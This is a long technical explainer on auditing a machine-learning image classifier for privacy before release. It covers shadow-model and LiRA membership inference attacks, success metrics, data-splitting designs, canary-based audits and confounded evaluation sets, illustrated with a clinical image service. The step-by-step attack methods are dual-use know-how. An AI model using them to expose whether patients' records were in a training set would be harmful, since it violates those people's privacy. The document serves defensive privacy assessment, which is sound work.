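# Assessing a machine-learning service for inference attacks before release: how data splits, training-set size, training budget and model architecture change the measured risk

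## What inference attacks reveal and how their success is measured

A machine-learning model is fitted to examples and can retain traces of individual ones. An inference attack tries to use those traces to learn about the training data, or the people in it, from the model's outputs or parameters. A developer can run the same attacks on its own model before release and use their success to estimate what an outsider could learn.

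Suppose a developer has 40,000 labelled clinical images, divided equally among 10 classes. It holds out 8,000 and uses the other 32,000 to fine-tune a pre-trained model, meaning that it continues the training of an existing image model. Before release, the developer wants to know how much the service would reveal about the patients whose images were used for training.

### What a classifier returns

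When a user submits an image, the classifier returns a prediction vector of ten probabilities that add up to one, each giving the model's confidence in one class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, which for classifiers is usually −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.51 when p is 0.6, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Each pass over the training data pushes p towards 1 for the records in it, but p rises for other records only as far as the learned patterns also apply to them.

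The difference can be large even in a model that performs well. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (LiRA is an attack explained below), Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The average loss was 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on new ones. These losses correspond to geometric mean confidences of about 99.7% and 80%.

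### Membership, attributes and access

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set. Records in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. The attacker normally already has the record, such as an image and its label, and wants to learn only whether it is a member. If the developer trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's record is a member reveals their diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, distinguish two ways in which revealing membership does harm. The record may contain a confidential field, which the attacker can then link to a person. Or the whole dataset may come from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction programme, so that being in it is itself confidential.

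They also think the threat is weaker than most of the literature supposes. To be certain of someone's confidential value, an attacker needs training data that cover the whole population, since otherwise another person with the same known characteristics could be the one in the dataset. But if the data cover everyone, learning that someone is in them reveals nothing new. This argument limits an attacker who knows only a few characteristics. It seems to apply much less when the attacker has the patient's actual scan and the dataset is sensitive as a whole, because membership in a training set of patients with one disease reveals the diagnosis even though the set covers a small part of the population. The risk for the ten-class image service therefore depends a good deal on what the classes are and which clinics supplied the images.

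Attribute inference means deducing an undisclosed property of a person from the model, usually with some of that person's other data. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age, weight and drug dose might use a dosing model to work out the patient's genotype. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *attribute inference attacks* slightly more narrowly, covering only people whose records were in the training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that anyone who can guess attributes better for people in the training data than for others can infer membership with exactly the same advantage. A model that leaked nothing about membership would therefore leak no attributes in this sense, though it could still reflect patterns that hold for everybody.

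An attacker's options also depend on access. With black-box access, the attacker submits inputs and reads outputs, like any customer of an online service. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters. Jebreel and Sánchez, summarizing earlier work, consider black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the loss on a record is the strongest single predictor of membership. An attacker who knows the correct label can compute that loss from the confidence the model returns.

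### The shadow-model attack

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought membership inference to machine learning with an attack on commercial prediction services. A customer of Google's or Amazon's service uploaded a dataset, the service trained a model of undisclosed type, and the customer received an interface for querying it. An outsider who queries such a model knows neither its structure nor its members, the records it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained shadow models, which imitate the target, on records they chose themselves, so they knew each shadow model's members. Because they could not tell what type of model the service had built, they used the same service to build the shadow models.

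They then queried each shadow model with its own training records, labelling the outputs "in", and with an equal number of other records, labelling those outputs "out". They used the labelled outputs to train one classifier for each class of the original task to tell "in" from "out". To attack the target model, they passed its prediction vector for a record, along with the record's correct label, to the classifier for that class. The method works to the extent that models from the same service, trained on similar data, behave alike on their training records.

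Shokri and colleagues tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that blind guessing is right half the time. They measured the attack's precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of records flagged as members that really were members. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records to recognize 100 purchase styles, precision for the median class was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's default configuration. Against a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays, precision exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 classes. Against a Google model that predicted income bracket from census data, it was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. When the shopping records were sorted into ten styles instead of 100, overall precision fell from 93.5% to 55.0%. The highest figures came from tasks with many more classes than the clinical image service has.

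### LiRA, step by step

Some training records change a model more than others. Nearly every model is confident about an ordinary picture, whether or not it trained on that picture, but a model tends to be confident about a strange or mislabelled picture only if it trained on it. Applying a single loss cut-off to every record confuses the two cases. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which judges each record separately by comparing the model's confidence on it with that of models trained with and without it.

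1. Train a number of shadow models, each on a random half of the available records. Every record is then in the training set of half the models (its IN models) and missing from the other half (its OUT models). With 256 shadow models, each record has 128 of each.
2. Query all the shadow models with the record under test and note each one's confidence p in the correct class.
3. Convert each confidence to φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the logit. Raw confidences crowd up against 1, and the logit spreads them out: 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. The converted values follow a bell curve fairly closely, which the raw ones do not.
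4. Fit one Gaussian to the IN values, with mean m₁ and variance s₁², and another to the OUT values, with mean m₀ and variance s₀².
5. Query the target model, convert its confidence to a value z in the same way, and compute the ratio Λ = N(z; m₁, s₁²) / N(z; m₀, s₀²), the height of the IN curve at z divided by the height of the OUT curve.
6. Flag the record as a member if Λ exceeds a threshold τ.

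An invented example with all variances equal to 1 shows what the ratio adds. For an unusual scan, the IN values centre on 7 and the OUT values on 4, and the target model gives z = 7. The ratio is e^4.5, about 90, which is strong evidence of membership. For a routine scan, the centres are 9 and 8.8, and the target gives z = 9. The ratio is 1.02, so the attacker learns practically nothing. An attack that used only the loss would pick the routine scan as the likelier member, because the model is more confident about it.

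LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at a given false-alarm rate. That guarantee applies to the true distributions, whereas LiRA uses two fitted curves over one number, so its performance has to be measured. Carlini and colleagues added the components one at a time on CIFAR-10 and recorded the share of members caught when the attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. A plain cut-off on the loss caught 0.0%. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised this to 1.7%, using the logit raised it to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

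Offline LiRA requires less computation than the full attack because it needs only OUT models. It measures how improbable the target model's confidence would be if the record were a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found it at most a fifth weaker than the full attack at that false-alarm rate, whereas Jebreel and Sánchez found it about two-thirds weaker on their own CIFAR-10 models. An assessor who uses the offline version may therefore understate the risk substantially.

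### Counting successes

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Lowering τ raises both, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Researchers usually fix the FPR at a small value, often 0.1%, and report the TPR at that value.

Jebreel and Sánchez divided 50,000 CIFAR-10 images so that each model had about 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR averaged 10.3%, which is about 2,570 correct flags and 25 false alarms. Random flagging that produced 25 false alarms would catch, on average, 25 members. LiRA's ratio of roughly a hundred correct flags to each false alarm assumes as many non-members as members, and a real attacker usually faces far more non-members.

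The other common measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the same models, Jebreel and Sánchez report both measures:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Members flagged (of 25,000) | Non-members flagged (of 25,000) |
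|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, full version | 0.765 | 10.27% | about 2,570 | 25 |
| LiRA, offline version | 0.556 | 3.26% | about 815 | 25 |
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.600 | 0.097% | about 24 | 25 |

The single-threshold attack has a higher AUC than offline LiRA, but it is worthless when measured by the number of people it exposes, because it flags as many non-members as members.

An average measure of an attack's success can exaggerate the risk, because it also counts the non-members that the attack correctly rules out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a loss attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time, but these were non-members. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes a similar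 case, in which an attack reached an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10 largely because the model had low confidence on the non-members.

An attack with low average accuracy can also be dangerous to some people. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. It is right 50.05% of the time (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5). An attack that is right about every user with probability 50.05% has the same accuracy but identifies nobody with confidence. In a training set of 32,000 images, the first attack would expose 32 patients with certainty, although its accuracy would round to 50%.

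### The generalisation gap

Developers already track one quantity that bears on all this, the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Yeom and colleagues worked out exactly what a very simple attacker gains from it. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on a record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, and otherwise "member". The TPR is then 1 − (average training loss)/B and the FPR is 1 − (average test loss)/B. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's membership advantage as TPR minus FPR. The ones cancel, and

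advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / B,

which is the generalisation gap divided by the loss bound.

If a classifier's loss is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, then B = 1 and the attacker's advantage equals the accuracy gap. The attacker then uses a very crude rule, which is to call every correctly classified record a member. The CIFAR-10 models above were right on 99.94% of training images and 93.63% of new ones, so the advantage is 6.31 percentage points. At that advantage, the rule flags about 24,985 members together with about 23,400 non-members. An accuracy gap therefore guarantees that some attack beats guessing, but it does not guarantee that anyone can tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

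A small accuracy gap also does not prove that a model is safe. The theorem gives the success of one crude attack and does not limit how well a better one can do. LiRA identified a tenth of the members of these same models with almost no false positives, and the six-point accuracy gap gave little indication of this. The loss ratio, average test loss divided by average training loss, was 71. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps that differed a hundredfold in TPR at 0.1% FPR, although models with larger gaps were generally easier to attack.

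Yeom and colleagues also showed that a malicious training program can add secretly keyed examples to the training data so that the model generalises almost as well as before, but anyone with the key can tell almost perfectly which records it was trained on. This matters mainly to developers who rely on other people's closed training software. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, found vulnerable records without any such tampering. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they found 16 whose membership they could infer with over 90% precision in about 74% of the models they trained, and none of those models was overfitted. Their result on cancer records was much weaker, with similar precision for five patients in only 3.2% of models. When a model generalises well, the remaining risk seems to be concentrated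 on a few unusual records, which an average over the whole dataset can easily miss.

### Four settings that move the numbers

None of these figures depends on the dataset alone. The split determines how many members and non-members can be tested and which data the shadow models train on. Each record tends to have less influence as the training set grows. The training budget, mainly the number of epochs (passes over the training data), determines how much the model's confidence on members keeps rising after its performance on new data has levelled off. Architecture also matters. Carlini and colleagues found that larger networks within a family were easier to attack. The Google shopping model leaked more than an Amazon model with a wider accuracy gap.

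An assessor can change several of these without meaning to. If the developer of the image service copied the usual LiRA design and trained on a random half of its 40,000 images, the model under test would have 20,000 members, while the model released to users will have 32,000.

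## Writing down the deployed configuration and the attacker

Before running any attack, the assessor has to decide what the result should describe, because each choice needs a different experiment. The result could describe the release model itself, the training recipe (and so any model it could produce), or the risk to one particular record.

### Model, recipe or record

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, make the difference precise by treating membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a member or a non-member of the training set, and the attacker guesses which it is. Many rounds give the attacker's TPR and FPR, and the meaning of these rates depends on what the challenger keeps fixed between rounds.

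If the challenger keeps the dataset and the trained model fixed and redraws only the record, the result describes that one model, so this is the game to run on a release model. The developer of the image service can run it directly, because it knows which 32,000 images are members and has 8,000 that are not. The result shows how well an attacker could separate the two groups on the model that clinics will query, but not how well one could do so after the next retraining.

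If the challenger draws new data and trains a new model in every round, the result is an average over all the models the training procedure might produce. A developer needs this average when the release model does not exist yet, or when they plan to retrain every few months. The LiRA figures that Jebreel and Sánchez report are close to such an average, since each of their 256 models served as the target in turn.

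To measure the risk to one patient, the challenger trains models with and without that patient's record. It can redraw the rest of the training data each time or keep it fixed. This choice can change the measured risk because a scan that is unusual in one dataset may resemble many scans in another.

Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, compared each record's risk in the actual dataset with the usual estimate, which averages over many randomly drawn datasets. They trained half of their test models on the actual dataset and half on the same dataset with the record under test swapped for another, so that otherwise only the random starting weights varied. They called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC on it exceeded 0.8. With 1,000 census records and Synthpop, a program that generates artificial records resembling real ones, the usual estimate rated 94% of the high-risk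 records as low-risk. With an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it missed 40% of the high-risk records, or 67% when the criterion was TPR at an FPR of 10%.

These miss rates leave out the records that an average over datasets makes look more exposed than they are in the developer's actual dataset. Guépin and colleagues suspect that the image classifier did better because its dataset was larger, in which case the error might be smaller still for 32,000 images. Even so, an assessor who wants to reassure a particular patient should not rely on the average.

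The more exact test takes a lot of computation. With 256 models per record, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 128 models trained on the full dataset can be reused for every record, but each record also needs 128 models trained without it. Testing 100 patients would therefore take 12,928 training runs. The developer of the image service would probably reserve this test for a short list of unusual scans and assess the release model as a whole for the other patients.

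### ML-Doctor and its 20 models

Published attack results describe a specific setup, but they are easily misread as describing a whole class of services. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) is a good example because it describes its setup in full. It compares four attacks that earlier researchers had mostly studied separately: membership inference; attribute inference; model inversion, which reconstructs training images or a typical image of a class; and model stealing, which builds a copy of a model from its answers.

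They used four image datasets, shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, and divided each dataset at random into four equal parts. They used one part to train the target model, one to test it, and the other two to train and test the attacker's shadow model, so each target trained on only a quarter of the data. They trained five architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG19, Xception and a small network called SimpleCNN) on every dataset, which made 20 target models. Each model trained for 300 epochs with a mild penalty on large parameters, and they ran every experiment ten times. Attackers had black-box or white-box access to the model, and their auxiliary data was part of the target's training set, a shadow dataset from the same source, or nothing. They tested five of the six combinations, leaving out black-box access with no auxiliary data because they considered it unlikely to succeed.

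All 20 target models reached a training accuracy of 1.000, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.517 to 0.916.

Liu and colleagues found that membership inference worked better on more complex datasets. Against ResNet18 trained on STL10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, a white-box attacker with a shadow dataset had 91.1% accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. A black-box attacker's accuracy against ResNet18 was 68.4% higher (in relative terms) on STL10 than on FMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

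The table below shows their figures for SimpleCNN. The "simple rule" column, calculated from their test accuracies, gives the accuracy of an attacker who calls every correctly classified image a member. This is the crude rule from the discussion of the generalisation gap. Both attacks in the table used a shadow dataset.

| Dataset, from simplest to most complex | Training images | Test accuracy | Simple rule | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
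|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 17,500 | 0.903 | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.580 |
| UTKFace (faces, 4 classes) | 5,503 | 0.818 | 0.591 | 0.626 | 0.660 |
| CelebA (faces, 8 classes) | about 50,650 | 0.707 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.721 |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles, 10 classes) | 3,250 | 0.517 | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.823 |

The black-box attack never beat the simple rule by more than about 3.5 percentage points, and on CelebA it did no better. Most of its success came from how many new images the models misclassified. The white-box attack was more successful, especially on CelebA and STL10. The effect of dataset complexity is hard to separate from that of training-set size because STL10 is both the most complex dataset and the smallest. But size cannot explain everything, because CelebA leaked more than UTKFace despite having about nine times as many training images.

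Across the 20 models, the accuracy of black-box membership inference correlated at −0.821 with the success of model stealing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a model that has memorised its training set is more vulnerable to membership inference but harder to copy for someone who lacks that set. Copies of ResNet18 agreed with the original on 92.7% of test images for FMNIST but only 52.4% for STL10. If they are right, an owner who reduces training to protect patients' privacy may make the model easier to steal. But the 20 models come from only four datasets, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between datasets. Attribute inference showed no clear relation to overfitting.

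The design is sensible for comparing attacks because every attack was run on the same models under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues also released their software, which owners can run on their own models and training data to learn about their own services. The published accuracies, however, come from models trained for 300 epochs and, for STL10, on 325 images per class. An owner who trains for ten epochs on 3,200 images per class cannot estimate its risk from any row of the published table.

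Such an owner's risk may not be lower. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) argue in *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought* that results on overfitted models should not be applied to models that generalise well, which they found comparatively robust. However, they judged attacks by accuracy on balanced test sets, which can hide a few badly exposed people.

Researchers' models can also understate the risk of a carefully trained service. For *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers and compared those published with security research, mostly on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), with those trained for the best possible performance. Some of the security models performed poorly at their own task, and these appeared less vulnerable to membership inference than well-trained models with a similar accuracy gap.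 Zhang and colleagues also note that training procedure and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) can drastically change how a model behaves, even with the same architecture and dataset.

### The configuration sheet

An assessor should therefore write down the deployed configuration before choosing a test, in more detail than a product description would contain. In a November 2026 experiment on chest X-rays, Askari and Golnari (2026, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*) trained small classifiers, called heads, to recognise findings in the images. The heads sat on top of an unchanged encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Two heads, each with 512 hidden units, differed only in training time, with one trained for 5 epochs and the other for 30. Both had a diagnostic AUC of 0.770 on the test patients. The membership attack's AUC was 0.694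 against the first and 0.907 against the second, and its TPR at 0.1% FPR rose from 2.5% to 12.6%. A sheet listing only the encoder, head, dataset and test performance would have been the same for both.

The image service still needs values for everything the report has left open. The training settings below follow those Jebreel and Sánchez used to fine-tune the same network on small photographs. The other values are illustrative.

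| Item | Image service |
|---|---|
| Training data | 32,000 images, 3,200 in each of 10 classes, one image per patient |
| Held-out data | 8,000 images, 800 per class, with no role in training or in choosing settings |
| Architecture | ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network |
| Starting point | Parameters pre-trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs; fine-tuning changes all layers |
| Epochs and stopping rule | 10 epochs; the developer always keeps the final model |
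| Optimisation | AdamW, a standard training algorithm, with 64 images per update, so 5,000 updates in all |
| Regularisation | 25% dropout (switching off random units during training); weight decay of 0.05 (shrinking the parameters) |
| Augmentation | Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes; CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another |
| Training and held-out loss and accuracy | Entered once the release model exists |
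| Output | All ten probabilities, unrounded |
| Access | Registered clinics, up to 1,000 queries a day per account; parameters stay on the developer's server |
| Other models trained on these patients | None |

The stopping rule affects the test data as well as the model. If the developer used the 8,000 held-out images to pick the best of the ten epochs, those images would have had some influence on the release model and would no longer be entirely clean non-members. Keeping the model from the last epoch avoids this problem, with some risk of training too long.

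The description of the model's starting point should include what the pre-training data contained. RAD-DINO, the encoder in Askari and Golnari's 0.907 result, was pre-trained partly on images from CheXpert, the dataset they tested it on. They therefore treat the result as an upper bound for an encoder suited to the task. A hospital that fine-tunes a medical model trained partly on its own archive could be in a similar position, and an attack that counts only fine-tuning images as members would mislabel some patients as non-members.

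The entry "one image per patient" keeps the example simple, but patients in clinical datasets often contribute several similar records, as Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) note in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*. They add that earlier research mostly measured attacks across all records together. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), the researchers want developers to assess new models at the level of individual patients before release.

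The assessor then has to choose how to combine a patient's images into one score. Askari and Golnari first scored each patient by their most exposed image, and the number of images a patient had seemed to explain 19% to 33% of the variation in risk. When they used the average over a patient's images, or one image at random, that share mostly fell to 4% or less. The maximum tends to rise with the number of images, even by chance. It is still a reasonable measure if the attacker might hold a patient's whole file, so the sheet should state which score the assessor used and why.

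The last row matters because two models can reveal more together than either does alone. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that combines several models trained on the same patients' skin-lesion images for different purposes. A model that predicted age looked nearly safe when audited alone, with an attack AUC close to 0.5, but the combined attack still gained substantially. If the image service's developer later trains a second model on the same 32,000 patients, the first model's sheet will be out of date.

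### Specifying the attacker

The assessor has to specify the attacker separately from the deployed configuration. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) surveys formal definitions of privacy attacks on machine learning and finds that, for membership inference alone, small differences between variants can substantially alter results. Its framework works as a checklist. The assessor states the attacker's goal (one record, or a person who may have several), access to the model, auxiliary data, any limits on queries or computing power, and who chooses the record under attack, which is easy to overlook. Drawing the record at random measures the risk to an average patient, fixing it in advance measures the risk to that individual, and letting the attacker choose it measures the worst case.

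Attackers can have more levels of access than black-box and white-box. Some services return only the most likely class, so the attacker cannot compute the loss. An attacker may also know the architecture, some training settings or the public model the developer started from. Salem and colleagues call this grey-box access, and a developer gives it to everyone by naming the base model in the product documentation.

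How much auxiliary data helps an attacker depends on how the attacker uses it. Liu and colleagues gave some attackers 70% of the target's real training set, and these did only slightly better at membership inference than attackers with a shadow dataset. But those attackers used the known members only as labelled examples for a classifier. Guépin and colleagues gave their strongest attacker knowledge of the entire training set, except whether it included the record under test, and built the attack around that particular dataset. The attack's mean AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.792. Few outsiders will know that much about the training set, though an insider might.

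The source of the auxiliary data can also distort the result. Ye and colleagues recommend that the data for building and evaluating an attack resemble the target's training data. If all the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from another with a different scanner, an attack could separate them by the look of the images and score well against a model that had memorised nothing. The assessment can also understate the risk if the attacker tunes the attack on data unlike the assessor's test data.

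For the image service, a suitable attacker is close to the one that Jebreel and Sánchez define, who is well equipped but has no advantage that a real outsider would lack. This attacker holds a patient's scan, knows its correct class and wants to know whether it is among the 32,000. They have a clinic's account and see all ten probabilities. They also have a large set of similar labelled scans, know that the service is a ResNet-18 fine-tuned from ImageNet, can guess the other settings approximately, and can train 256 shadow models. They must set the decision threshold from those shadow models, because using the release model's scores on its own members would require already knowing who the members are. They also cannot assume that half of the patients they test are members.

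The query limit does little to protect a single patient. Jebreel and Sánchez's version of LiRA queries the model with 18 slightly altered copies of each image, so one account could test 55 scans a day. The limit would slow a search through many patients, since testing 10,000 scans would take one account about six months. But if the developer later installs the model on the clinics' own computers, the attacker gains the parameters and unlimited queries, and the assessor has to write a new specification and repeat the test.

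## Dividing the data into members, non-members and shadow sets

A membership test needs images that the model did not train on, because false alarms can only be counted on non-members. These should come from the same population as the training images, and the safest way to get them is to set them aside at random before training. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether the model trained on them, so any systematic difference in its confidence comes from training.

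Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, liken the random split of records into members and non-members to a randomised trial. Without random assignment, an attack can succeed against a model that leaks nothing, as in the earlier case of two hospitals with different scanners. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, an attack can tell them apart by vocabulary and topic alone.

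Randomly chosen non-members must be held out of training, so a developer who holds out more images gets a more precise test but trains on fewer. A model trained on fewer images may leak more about each of them.

### What each design does to 40,000 images

A four-way split, which Liu and colleagues used for *ML-Doctor*, takes the least compute. In the image service, 10,000 images would train the model under test, 10,000 would be its non-members, and the other 20,000 would train and test a single shadow model. The attacker's data would then not overlap with the target's, which is realistic for an outsider. But the model under test would learn from 1,000 images per class, compared with 3,200 at release, so its result would need a large correction for training-set size.

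LiRA's usual half-in, half-out design needs no separate shadow data, because each model trains on a random 20,000 images and any of them can be the target, with the others as its shadow models. Each training set is closer in size to the release model's, at 62.5% of it, but none of these models is the release model.

The developer can instead test the release model itself, with its 32,000 members and the 8,000 images it held out. Data for the shadow models is harder to find, but each can be trained on a fresh random 32,000 of the 40,000 images, which matches the size of the target's training set. With 256 shadow models, each image is in the training set of about 205 and missing from about 51. To match the 128 OUT models per image of the half split, the developer would need 640 shadow models. These shadow models also learn from many of the real members, which gives the assessor's attack somewhat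 better information than a clinic would have, so the result probably errs towards overstating the risk.

Another option is to randomise only a small number of marker records, called canaries, during the release training run. The table compares all four designs. The figures in its last column are based on ten epochs throughout, 256 models in each of the two LiRA designs, and compute proportional to the number of images.

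| Design | Images the tested model trains on | Non-members | False alarms at 0.1% FPR | Extra training, in release-model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal parts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | about 0.6 |
| Half in, half out | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 160 |
| Held-out set, release model | 32,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 256 |
| 1,000 canaries among the 32,000 | about 31,500 | about 500 | 0.5 | none, or about 3 to design the canaries |

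### Canaries and a single training run

Auditors first used canaries to check claims of differential privacy (DP), a training guarantee that bounds how much any one record can change the model. The bound is a number ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The traditional audit trains hundreds of models with and without one canary, because each run yields only one observation. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many observations from one run:

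1. Choose m records and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. Train once on the chosen records and all the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary, for example by its loss.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If training satisfies DP with parameter ε, each membership guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given count than the number of heads in the same number of independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with this probability, apart from a small term for the failure probability that most guarantees allow. Too many correct guesses are therefore evidence that the claimed ε is too low.

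Suppose an auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 150 right. At 95% confidence, luck accounts for at most √(½ × 200 × ln 20), or about 17, of the correct guesses. Subtracting those leaves an accuracy of 66.3%, and ln(0.663/0.337) = 0.68, so the audit rules out any ε below 0.68. The method also works on models trained without DP, where the figure is a lower limit on how much they leak.

Steinke and colleagues put 5,000 canaries among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For models with proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced test accuracy from 78% to 76%. The auditor in this experiment could observe every training step and inserted artificial parameter updates instead of images. When the auditor could only insert images and query the finished model, the bounds were weaker, and adding ordinary training data weakened them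 further.

Part of the weakness comes from the canaries. If two of them look alike, training on one raises the model's confidence on the other, so a canary that was left out can look as if it was included. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, therefore looked for images that strongly affect their own score and hardly affect each other's, then altered them to strengthen both properties. With 1,000 canaries on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the audit detected 31% of the optimised images, 22% of mislabelled images and 5% of ordinary images, which is no better than chance. The 31% is an average over 15 runs, and the worst run detected 17%. Designing the canaries took 1.2 hours, compared with at least 96 hours for an earlier method.

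Other work changes how the auditor uses the scores. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant that trains on one random canary from each set of K and has the auditor identify it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the full distribution of scores instead of reducing each score to a yes or no. Dagréou and colleagues still find single-run audits weaker than multi-run audits.

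The chance-level result for ordinary images does not show that the image service would resist a stronger attack. A single-run audit has no shadow models, so it applies one loss cut-off to every record. That kind of attack did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 models from which LiRA identified a tenth of the members. Mislabelled canaries would give a stronger signal, but about 500 of them would enter the training set, and a clinical model trained with 1.6% of its labels deliberately wrong is hard to defend. The developer could insert them in a separate copy of the model, but that would require another training run. Canaries seem best suited to checking a DP guarantee, or to auditing a model too expensive to train twice.

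### The smallest false-positive rate a sample supports

With 8,000 non-members, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% means 8 false alarms, and a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.0125%. The test cannot measure an FPR of 0.001%, because that would be 0.08 of a false alarm.

Zero false alarms in a small sample would not prove that the true false-positive rate (FPR) is as low as 0.001%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses in its audit, gives an upper limit on the true rate from the number of false alarms. With 8,000 non-members, the 95% limit is 0.037% for no false alarms and 0.18% for 8, a measured rate of 0.1%. To support a claim of 0.001%, the assessor would need about 300,000 non-members with no false alarms, over seven times the whole dataset. The half split gives a slightly tighter limit at the same measured rate, about 0.15% for 20 false alarms among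 20,000. The 1,000 canaries include only about 500 non-members, enough to measure an FPR of 5% (25 false alarms) but far too few for 0.1%.

These limits assume that the assessor fixed the threshold before looking at the non-members. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found that many audits try several thresholds on the same data and report the best result. Steinke and colleagues did this with the number of guesses, and acknowledged that it lowered their confidence level. In the earlier audits that Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed, the reported lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bounds up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data, which an assessor already does by setting it from the shadow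 models.

### Members and non-members from different periods or sources

Many evaluations have no random non-members, because the researchers did not train the model and had to collect members and non-members afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight of these evaluation sets and built attacks that never query the model. These attacks did better on all eight sets than the best published attacks that query the model. In one set, the members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members were pages from 2023 or later. The best published attack caught 43.2% of members at an FPR of 5%. Checking whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%.

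Matching the groups afterwards did not fully solve the problem. In LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, the non-members were chosen so that their captions were, on average, hard to tell from the members'. But the non-members' captions had been machine-translated into English, and the translations lacked some unusual characters in the originals. Das and colleagues used such traces to identify 8.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 2.5% for the best attack on the model. In a set of old books, one clue was whether a web link ended in ".htm" or ".html". Clinical images could carry similar clues in their file headers, borders or compression.

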